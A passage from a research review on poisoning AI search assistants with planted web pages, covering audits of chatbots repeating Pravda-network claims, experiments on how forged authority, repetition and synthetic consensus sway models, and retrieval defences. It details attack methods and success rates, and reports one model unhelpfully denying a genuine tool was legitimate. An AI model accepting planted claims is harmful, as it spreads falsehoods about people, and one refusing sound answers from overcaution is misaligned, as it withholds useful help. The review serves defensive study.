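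In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in about 33% of answers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a 24% failure rate on the network's claims, even with non-responses included.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. On April 22, 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

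Several differences could explain the gap. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including smaller ones, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four of the most popular. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They also criticised NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters, for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules. Without those, outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributed. The 5% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 prompts, even though each was repeated many times.

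Alyukov and colleagues attributed the Pravda citations to data voids. Almost all of the 34 citations came from narrow prompts on subjects that mainstream media had barely covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argued that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of prompt.

That prediction seems too strong, because flooding should work best on topics with few reliable pages. Lawfare describes how disinformation can exploit these gaps, known as data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies material indiscriminately and doesn't seem to target data voids. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them anyway.

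The citations also explain few of the false answers, since only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, a rate of 13.5% in both cities, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The other false answers may have drawn on different websites or on training data, or the models may have invented the claims, which Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out.

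Despite the dispute, NewsGuard blamed its poor June 2025 results partly on reliable information being scarce or late, which is essentially the data-void explanation. Full Fact's results also support that explanation. When it repeated its questions after the fact-check was online, every model that had misjudged a fake picture from a Ryanair flight answered correctly, and other corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles directly. Some errors remained, so publishing a reliable page helps but isn't always enough. It is still unclear how much the Pravda network's volume adds to the effect of missing information.

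Controlled comparisons could show whether an assistant's errors come from search results or from its training. A company could ask its assistant the same questions with the Pravda domains blocked from search, and again with search switched off. If the errors disappeared when the domains were blocked, the assistant must have been retrieving them. If they persisted without search, the model's training would be the more likely source. The test would also have to block copies on other websites.

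Testing the effect on training is more expensive, because it requires two otherwise identical models, one trained without the network's articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded Pravda domains from its training data, but a single model provides no comparison. *SWARM* (2026) provides human labels for Russian propaganda in search results, which could help researchers measure how often search tools return it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state-media articles and reports that a model's answers differ more between languages when it retrieves state media aimed at foreign audiences. Retrieved propaganda can therefore change answers, but this doesn't establish that the volume of Pravda articles does.

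The answer would affect which remedy to try first. Blocking known domains helps if the network is the main cause, but if the cause is data voids, the remedy is to publish reliable pages on neglected subjects.

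## What makes a model accept a planted claim?

Audits measure how often deployed assistants repeat false claims, but they rarely show why, because outsiders can't see everything the model read. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the documents, change one feature at a time and compare the answers. Most such experiments concern products or invented entities. None set out to measure how readily a model accepts a false claim that a real person has died or committed a crime, so applying the results to such claims involves some guesswork.

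### Getting found

Later work usually starts from the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which sets out two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The search tool must retrieve the text for the attacker's target question, and the model must then produce the attacker's answer when it reads the text. The paper's running example is the false claim that Tim Cook, best known for running Apple, was the chief executive of OpenAI.

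Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per question to databases of up to millions of genuine ones, and about 90% of the answers were the ones the attacker wanted. On one set of questions, with almost 2.7 million genuine texts in the database, 97% were. The attacker could neither read the database nor query the model. The size of the database offered little protection because a search tool passes only its top few results to the model, and the planted texts had to outrank only the genuine texts on the same narrow question.

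These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests used models from the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation, and the attacker could put texts straight into a closed collection. On the open web, a search engine may never index a planted page or may rank it too low to matter. An attack must still meet both conditions, though, so their probabilities multiply. If an assistant finds a false page in 20% of searches and accepts it in 80% of those, 16% of its answers will be false.

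Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured the two steps separately for systems that forecast events from the news. They added one invented article to an archive of genuine news. A system that searched once found the article in 17% of runs. They also rebuilt two leading commercial forecasters from published descriptions. Both forecasters use several agents that each run many searches, and at least one agent found the article in 88% of runs with one forecaster and 90% with the other.

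The more a model searches, the more likely it is to come across a planted page. It is also more likely to find evidence against the claim, but in a data void there may be none.

### How much one page can do

Zhang and Stadie then placed the invented article first among the five passages the model read before forecasting a share price or an event on a prediction market. Among forecasts that had originally gone against the attacker's preferred outcome, 82% switched sides on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. Some forecasts are unstable anyway, and 17% of the stock forecasts switched when the researchers simply reran the system. But a genuine article in the same position changed only about a third as many decisions as the invented one.

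All five models in the study were recent. On stock questions, the switching rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20.

One explanation is that the models couldn't tell the article was false, and a follow-up test roughly supports this. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the invented articles, but also for 46% of the genuine news. They could detect some difference between the two. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time, but assistants don't get that hint in practice.

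Unprompted doubt about whether the invented event had happened was also rare, appearing in only 4% to 6% of the written explanations for the forecasts. One of the rebuilt systems has a supervisor, a final step that reviews the agents' forecasts, and in 29% of runs its notes mentioned that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. These doubts almost never affected the forecast, because the supervisor could replace the agents' average only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

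Forecasting is an unusual task because a forecast should change when important news breaks. Whether someone has died is a settled fact, and there may be good evidence against a claim that they have. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) is a better test of how models handle such evidence. Shah and Ozgur generated four small internets containing 15,476 articles in total, all about invented people, companies and events, and discarded any question that GPT-5 could reliably answer without searching. The models being tested could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, and several articles supported each true answer.

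GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly with ordinary search results, but only 18.2% when Shah and Ozgur put one false article at the top of the first search, even though the true articles were still available. The agents rarely searched further after encountering the contradiction, and they reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

All six models were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Because the worlds were invented, the models also couldn't use their memory to reject some falsehoods, as they normally could. The test is therefore closer to a question about a private person than to one about a celebrity.

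### Which sources carry weight

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether it matters who makes the claim, which neither of the experiments above did. They used 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took descriptions of fictional people, places, organisations and other things, and changed one detail in each, such as a person's nationality or date of birth. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions.

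Schuster and colleagues gave the model the two versions as tables and had it choose between two answers, A and B. They recorded the probability it gave to A, first with no source for either table and then with each table attributed to a different source. The source preference is the difference between the two probabilities. If the probability of A rises from 50% to 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because the order of the options often affects a model's choice.

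Models mostly ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Official-sounding names and follower counts are both easy to fake. The sources in the experiment were invented, and the models had only their names to judge them by.

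When neither version had a source, nothing in the material could settle the question, so the right response was to abstain. In a separate test, Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without sources. The larger models generally did better, but Qwen2.5 32B gave the option 59.4% without sources, while OLMo-2 32B, a model of the same size, gave it 0.2%.

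Ranking sources doesn't protect a model when only one source addresses the question. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated adding a short sentence promoting an invented product or service to the search extract of one user-written page, such as a Reddit thread. When the search returned the altered extract, three open research agents running GPT-4o mini named the invented product or service in 38% to 51% of their reports. One of the researchers told 404 Media, for its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same.

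That remark seems to contradict the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found because the two experiments tested different situations. In one, a government agency and a social media user directly contradicted each other. In the other, the added sentence was only a recommendation, and no official page denied that the product existed. An accusation against a private person is usually like the second case. Courts don't publish lists of people who haven't committed crimes, so no official page contradicts the accusation.

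### Repetition and apparent agreement

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether a larger number of sources could outweigh a more authoritative one. They compared a claim from a government agency, the highest-ranked source, with one from social media users, who ranked among the lowest, and presented the users' claim in three ways.

| Condition | How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it, in points |
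| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tables | Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
| One table | One table credited to both users | 6.17 |
| Repetition | Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |

In the first and third conditions, every model switched to the social media version. In the second, where two users supported the claim but its text appeared only once, the models kept to the government version. Repeating the text therefore affected the models' answers much more than a second person's agreement did, even when the same person supplied both copies and the second added no information.

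Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. One copy stayed fixed and answered questions in which each table appeared once. They trained the other on the same questions with one table repeated, pushing its answer probabilities towards those of the fixed copy. A smaller part of the training kept its answers from drifting when no table was repeated.

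This, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a claim from a government source conflicted with an unattributed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Its training had covered only newspapers and named people, so what it learned carried over to new types of source. But the result comes from one small model working with neat tables, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on ordinary web pages.

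A second study, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), used real search results. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that each call for recommending a product or service. The researchers stored genuine Google results for each question and replaced one or three of the ten with planted pages. Each of the 13 models faced 308 cases, because it answered every question once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated cases in which the model recommended the attacker's product.

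| Manipulation | Average success rate | Highest for any model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden command to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statement | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One forged institutional source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus of three sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Forged authority plus two pages citing it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The planted pages always appeared in the first results, so these rates cover only *PoisonedRAG*'s second condition. The rates would be lower on the live web, where searches never find some planted pages.

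Commands hidden in a page almost never worked, probably because developers have trained models to ignore them. More successful manipulations instead supplied false evidence and left the model to draw the conclusion. The contrast was clearest with Gemini 3 Flash, where hidden commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases and claims presented as fact, hidden in the same parts of the page, succeeded in 18.2%.

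Chen and colleagues varied the planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash to separate the effect of more sources from the effect of repetition. One planted page from the synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time, two from different apparent sources 55%, and three 77%. The success rate stayed roughly flat when they showed one, two or three copies of a single institutional source. The position of the planted pages in the results made no significant difference. Shah and Ozgur attribute GPT-5's collapse to the false article's top rank, but their main comparison was between a false article in first place and no false article, so its presence alone could explain much of the collapse.

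### Does repetition work or not?

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating one source had almost as much effect as adding a second source, while Chen and colleagues found that repetition had hardly any effect. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

The models differ, but size alone is an unlikely explanation. The open models were older and often much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, yet repetition swayed even the one with 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested repetition on only one model, so the other 12 might have behaved differently.

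The two studies also measured different things. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between answers and recorded small changes in probability. A model whose probability for the false answer rose from 10% to 40% would show a large effect of repetition but still give the true answer. SearchGEO counted a success only if the final answer recommended the product, and the model could reason, search again or recommend something else.

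The test material probably matters most. In the table experiment, the repeated claim filled two of the three tables, and no writing style, date or web address set the tables apart. In SearchGEO, three copies of a page still left seven genuine results. What counted as distinct sources also differed between the studies. The two social media users had posted identical tables, whereas SearchGEO's institution, news site and forum each had their own text. SearchGEO's success rates may therefore have risen partly because the extra texts added arguments, not just because there seemed to be more sources.

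Copies may also help little at the earlier step, when a search has to find the planted article. When Zhang and Stadie put eight versions of their invented article into the archive instead of one, the chance that a search would find at least one rose only from 21% to 28%, because the versions competed for the same query. Four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles raised the chance from 25% to 59%.

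My best reading of the evidence would be that repetition works when the model reads little else, and that varied pages work more widely. <br>

For a private person, search results may contain little else. Both effects could then help the complaint sites described earlier, which copied each other's accusations and so show the same text under several site names. No experiment has tested that combination on a current assistant. Pages that trace back to one author add no real evidence, however many there are, but a model can't easily detect their shared origin from the text alone.

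### Why some models resist

The choice of model made more difference than any other factor in SearchGEO. Across all six manipulations, the success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | All manipulations | Synthetic consensus | Forged authority plus citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
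| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The two Claude models show how much resistance can vary within one brand. Haiku is the cheaper of the two, and Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper model can get a less safe one without noticing.

The models at the top of the table seem to resist planted claims for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated, and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.36 times per case on average, which suggests it relied mostly on what it already knew. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per case and did worse than both, so searching more doesn't guarantee a better answer.

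If GPT-5.4 mini's resistance came from what it learned in training, it should disappear on subjects that its training barely covered. A smaller test by Chen and colleagues fits this. They asked for help choosing skills, which are add-ons that let an AI agent carry out tasks such as booking travel or running a payroll. The search results contained a synthetic consensus in favour of an invented skill. Across three agent systems, GPT-5.4 mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in none. Many private people are as poorly covered in training data as those add-ons, so poisoned results may succeed more often on questions about private people than tests on well-known products suggest.

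The drawback of Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score was that the model also denied something true because it looked like a fabrication. In ten cases with no planted pages, it never gave a useful answer about skills for OpenClaw, a genuine agent program. In eight of them, it denied that OpenClaw, or a way of adding skills to it, was legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer in all ten.

The stakes of the request seem to have contributed. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the tasks so that the agent only read information without acting on it, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was genuine, although three of the four answers were still unhelpful. Claude also made no false denials in 11 clean cases about another agent system and ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. The samples are tiny. Still, an allegation of a serious crime is also high-stakes,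 and a model that becomes more suspicious as the stakes rise could dismiss a genuine conviction.

The software around a model also affects whether it accepts a planted claim. Running Gemini 3 Flash in OpenClaw's standard set-up raised the success rate of the forged institutional source by 31.8 percentage points, but running DeepSeek V4 Flash in it lowered the rate by 11.4 points. Chen and colleagues didn't identify which part of the set-up was responsible. Results from testing a model through a developer interface may therefore not hold for the consumer product built on it.

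Success rates also miss partial effects. Chen and colleagues used a language model to score how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim, from 0 to 1. In 15% of the cases where forged authority plus citations failed to win a recommendation, the answer had still moved by at least 0.3. When the question is about a person, the equivalent might be an answer that does not call them a fraudster but mentions "concerns" about their business. Such an answer would pass a simple audit but could still harm them.

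GPT-5.4 mini was both the judge and one of the models under test, which is not ideal. Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of its judgments and agreed with all of them.

### Snippets and full pages

How much of each page a model reads also affects what it accepts. In their live tests, Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna often answers from snippets. For a controlled comparison, they gave Luna and six open-model configurations the same ten search results for each of 223 recently changed facts, including the 43 deaths mentioned earlier.

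Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of graded answers based on snippets and 2.3% of those that cited an opened page. Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76.0% of cases, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

These figures don't prove that opening a page prevents errors. Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate model, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap. A follow-up on 50 athletes who had changed clubs gives stronger evidence. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant page among the search results, it endorsed the athlete's old club in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page. When Walters and colleagues gave it the page, it made no such errors. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 cases to eight. Models given the page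 also didn't have to choose among ten results, so reading may not account for the whole improvement.

In the errors that remained, the models had the right page and still gave the old answer. A language model computes each word in a series of stages called layers, and Walters and colleagues estimated how strongly three open models favoured the old and the new club at each layer. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the model typically came to favour the new club in the upper layers, then switched back to the old one just before the end. The page had affected the computation but hadn't suppressed the remembered answer enough. The analysis covers only sports transfers and doesn't establish cause, but a similar process could lead a model to read a genuine death notice and still describe the person as living.

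All of these facts were outdated, not planted. Opening a page helps when the page is right and the snippet is old or misleading. SearchGEO is consistent with this, since its models generally had the page text too, and a false snippet above a neutral page succeeded in only 1.2% of cases. But opening a page doesn't correct a false claim if the page itself repeats it. SearchGEO's models had the full text of the planted pages and still accepted many of them.

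### From invented subjects to real people

The subject of a claim affects how easily models accept it. In the simulated web built by Yu and colleagues, models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family accepted 98.1% of false claims about commerce but 72.4% of those about mathematics. Yu and colleagues suggest that invented products blend in because real ones appear all the time. Deaths and arrests are also common, so models may accept false reports of them at a rate closer to that for commerce, but nobody has measured this. An accusation might also trigger a model's safety training and make it more cautious than it would be about a product.

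Researchers can't ethically test what makes a model accept a planted claim by spreading lies about real people. *FloodRAG*, an ongoing project, instead attacks only tennis players it has invented. Each player has a fixed record, including a nationality, a coach and a highest ranking, and the project publishes pages about them on websites it controls. It then checks whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot treat the players as real, and whether they answer questions about them about as well as they do for comparable real players with little coverage.

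The design separates two quantities that other studies tend to mix. The establishment dose is the amount of material needed before an assistant correctly describes a fictional player, and the attack dose is the number of false pages needed to change that description. The project plans to publish 1, 3, 10, 30 or more false pages and find the smallest number at which an assistant repeats the falsehood at least half the time. Dividing that number by the amount of accurate material about the player would show how much an established web presence protects against false claims.

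The design is relevant to questions about people partly because it tests both harmless falsehoods, such as a wrong ranking, and damaging ones, such as an invented ban from the sport. If it takes more pages to make models accept the damaging claims, they are applying some extra caution to accusations. The project will also delete the false pages and measure how long the assistants keep repeating the claims.

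*FloodRAG* has not published any results. Its comparison with real people will assume that if an assistant knows two players equally well, it will accept false claims about them equally readily. The project marks its pages so that future web crawlers can recognise them as fabricated, and an assistant that picked up those marks might reject claims it would otherwise have accepted. The scale may also start too high for some claims, since Germain's single page about hot dogs was enough to convince several assistants. However, nothing contradicted that page, whereas a false page about one of the tennis players will compete with an established record.

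## Does counting sources help when one actor controls most of them?

Counting sources helps only to the extent that they are independent, meaning that each learned of a fact separately and could be wrong without the others being wrong. Two newspapers that each sent a reporter to a trial are independent, but two that rewrote the same press release are not, even if both are honest.

### Five pages, one author

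Suppose five web pages accuse someone of a particular crime, and the odds that the person committed it were 1 to 10,000 before we read them. Each page would appear with probability 0.5 if the accusation were true and 0.05 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, reading one page multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 10.

If the five pages are independent, their ratios multiply to 100,000. The odds become 10 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of about 91%. If one author wrote all five, the other four pages followed automatically from a single decision to publish. Together the pages then multiply the odds by only 10, and the probability of guilt is about 0.1%.

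A reader usually doesn't know which of these is the case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pages share an author and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability of seeing all five is then:

- if the accusation is true, 0.9 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.078
- if it is false, 0.9 × 0.05⁵ + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005

The ratio is about 16, which leaves the probability of guilt below 0.2%. This is because five independent authors would almost never make the same false accusation (the chance is about 1 in 3 million), but it is fairly ordinary for one author to make it five times. If the accusation is false, the five pages are by far most likely to have come from a single author.

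Under these assumptions, extra pages can even weaken the case:

| Agreeing pages | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of one author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 |

The decline depends on the simplifying assumption that a single author would fill every page, but the main result holds without it. The five pages would make guilt more likely than not only if the chance of common authorship were below about 1 in 18,000, and nobody can be that sure that five unfamiliar websites don't share an author.

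The example also generously assumes that the single author is ten times more likely to publish the accusation if it is true than if it is false. Someone with a grudge may be just as likely to publish it if it is false, in which case the pages provide no evidence about guilt.

When counting sources, only the number of separate origins matters. Five pages from two independent origins multiply the odds by 100, and it takes four origins to reach even odds. One very reliable document can raise the odds more. A record that would appear with probability 0.5 if the accusation were true, but only 1 in 200,000 if it were false, multiplies the odds by 100,000, as much as five pages from five independent origins.

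### Copies and fake identities

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He argued that the larger group isn't necessarily more likely to be right. A follower who accepts whatever a guru believes will agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the odds that the guru is right stay the same whether one such follower agrees or a thousand do.

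Goldman argued that a second person's agreement adds evidence if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, even without complete independence. An editor who calls the court to check a story before reprinting it meets that condition. The reprint then adds some evidence, though less than a separate investigation would.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed a statistical test for detecting when one source has copied another. A question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accurate databases will agree on the right answers but rarely make the same mistakes unless one copied the other. The method uses shared errors to estimate the chance of copying, gives copied entries less weight, reassesses which answers look true, and repeats until the estimates settle.

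The method works best when each source makes many claims, because a website built around a single accusation has no track record to compare. But if five pages give the accused person the same wrong age or misspell their employer the same way, they probably have a common origin. An attacker can avoid leaving these shared errors by getting the incidental details right.

No test of this kind can be complete, and John Douceur of Microsoft Research explained why in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many members of a network. Without a central authority, members can check that two others are distinct only by testing their resources, for example by giving both a demanding computation at the same time. An attacker with the resources of ten ordinary members can therefore pass as ten. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because fake members can vouch for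 more fakes. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, fake ones are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

The web has no such authority. Anyone can buy several web addresses cheaply. Writing a different article for each one once took some effort, but a language model can now produce five in a minute.

An experiment in another field shows how an attacker can defeat similarity tests. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), hospitals train a medical model together and an attacker enrols fake hospitals. Three defences failed once half or more of the participants were fake. Another defence, which ignored participants whose contributions were too alike, worked even when 60% were fake, because the fakes all sent identical data. When the attacker added random noise to each fake's data, the fakes resembled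 one another less than the real hospitals did, and this defence failed too. The proposed remedy is to check each participant's identity before it can join, which a search engine can't do for every website.

### Voting among retrieved pages

Most technical defences against retrieval poisoning examine pages after the search tool retrieves them. Many rely on the honest-majority assumption, which is that most of the retrieved pages are genuine.

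The best-known voting method is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe as "isolate-then-aggregate". It works as follows:

1. Divide the retrieved pages into groups that don't overlap. Six pages might form three groups of two.
2. Have the model answer the question separately from each group, so that a planted page can affect only one answer.
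3. Extract the keywords from each answer, and count each keyword at most once per answer.
4. Discard keywords that appear in only a few answers.
5. Give the model the remaining keywords, without the pages, and have it write the final answer.

A second version combines the model's probabilities for each next word instead of counting keywords. In the original tests, RobustRAG cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%. For 38% of the questions in one set about recent news, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text contained. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, slightly above the undefended system's 69%.

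The tests mostly involved one planted passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues state that the task makes sense only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, so a majority of genuine passages may not be enough. Suppose a search for a private person returns two planted obituaries, one recent interview and seven directory entries. Eight of the ten pages are genuine, but only the interview is useful, so the planted pages outnumber the useful ones two to one.

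*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) raises the related objection that methods such as RobustRAG assume that each genuine document can answer the question by itself and that the search tool will find enough of them. These methods also run the model several times per question, which is slow and expensive.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting keywords. The model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The method then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. Its guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the pages are planted, or just under half if the contradiction checker makes no mistakes.

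This method could fail when other pages don't mention the planted claim. If a staff page doesn't mention a conviction, the model's answer from that page may be "can't tell", which doesn't contradict a planted page that reports one. The largest consistent set could then include every page, so the method would remove nothing.

The two research groups also disagree about search rankings. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on them because attackers can manipulate both rankings and timestamps. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation, so a high position is hard to fake. Their example is a search for the best-selling sedan in the United States, where many established pages compete. Few established pages compete for a private person's name, so Xiang and colleagues' caution seems more appropriate there.

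### When the planted pages are the majority

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested both voting methods against a false majority. They added three planted texts to 50 genuine candidates for each question, and the model read the top five. At least one planted text reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. In 52.9% of cases, all three did and formed a majority.

When at least one of the five retrieved texts was planted, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG each gave the attacker's answer 51.2% of the time, compared with 57.6% with no defence. They also cut accuracy on clean results from 32.8% to 21.6%. The attack success rate rose with the number of planted texts, from 22.8% with one to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three.

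Other defences use a model to turn each page into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, so a defender can look for pages whose embeddings lie far from the rest.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variation on this idea. It runs a separate small model on the question alone and then on the question with each page, and measures how much each page shifts the model's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic, and finds the centre of the remaining shifts with a kind of average that a minority of extreme values can't move far. It then removes the pages far from that centre and keeps at most half of those retrieved.

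With one planted page among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time in the main tests, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. With two planted pages, the rate stayed below 14%, but with four or more, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. RAGSentinel explicitly requires most sources to be honest.

Quan and colleagues argue that asserting a falsehood leaves a trace in the model's internal state that rewording can't remove. The failure at four planted pages suggests a simpler explanation: the method detects pages that disagree with the rest. If so, it would also remove a single genuine death notice among nine older pages that describe the person as living.

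*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of pages instead of single pages. From eight pages, it can form 56 combinations of three. It finds the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of these combinations, and builds the model's input from the combination at the region's centre. On two models, this lowered the attack success rate from 18–48% to 0–3%.

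Its guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of planted text, which is stricter than requiring most pages to be genuine. With eight pages, one planted page leaves 35 of the 56 three-page combinations clean, but two leave only 20, which voids the guarantee even though six of the pages are genuine.

### Treating agreement as a warning

If voting fails against coordinated pages, a defender can treat close agreement as a sign of coordination. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this, and it does not require most pages to be unpoisoned. It retrieves twice as many pages as usual, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. It then deletes the most suspicious group of three or more pages, judging each group by its size, its relevance to the question and how similar its pages are in meaning.

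Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with the voting methods on three sets of questions, using ten retrieved texts. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three sets.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |
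| GuardRAG | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

ReliabilityRAG helped both models when three texts were planted. When five were planted, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer more often with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence. One possible reason is that GPT-4o had learned many of the answers in training and could resist the planted texts when it was given all the texts together, but the selection step sometimes left it with only false ones.

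GuardRAG has the best numbers in the table, but its designers ran the comparison and used the kind of attack it was built to stop. When the attacker knew how GuardRAG worked and chose planted texts that were less alike, the attack succeeded 23% of the time. GuardRAG also deletes only groups of three or more texts, so it would have missed Germain's single hot-dog page and Stoner's two pages about his card-game title.

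The more serious problem is that genuine agreement can look like coordination, as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge. When they added reworded versions of correct texts, without any attack, GuardRAG deleted 35.6% of the genuine documents and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. When someone dies, many outlets often rewrite the same announcement. GuardRAG might delete all of these reports and leave the model with older pages that describe the person as living.

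Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with their filter, CoordGuard, which also looks for tight groups of relevant pages. The strict version cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean results fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A gentler version, which acted only on unusually tight groups, kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time.

RAGSentinel assumes that planted pages will be outliers, while GuardRAG assumes they will form a cluster. Either can be right, depending on how many planted pages the search returns, but the defender doesn't know that number in advance. A defender who chooses the wrong method may keep the planted pages and delete the genuine ones.

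### Judging the claims themselves

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges the credibility of individual statements instead of counting sources. It breaks each document into short statements that link a subject to an object, such as "Albert Einstein – was the first recipient in 1921 of – the Nobel Prize in Physics". A language model rates the credibility of each statement from 0 to 10. The system combines this rating with the statement's relevance to the question, then joins the best statements into a chain of reasoning. A single credible statement can therefore outweigh several false ones.

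In the main test, each question came with one misleading document. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer 19.3% of the time without a defence, and 55.1% with ReliableRAG and ideal credibility scores. With scores from a language model, the best result was 40.3%. Just removing documents with low scores gave 38.6%, so most of the benefit on this set came from the scores rather than the chains of reasoning.

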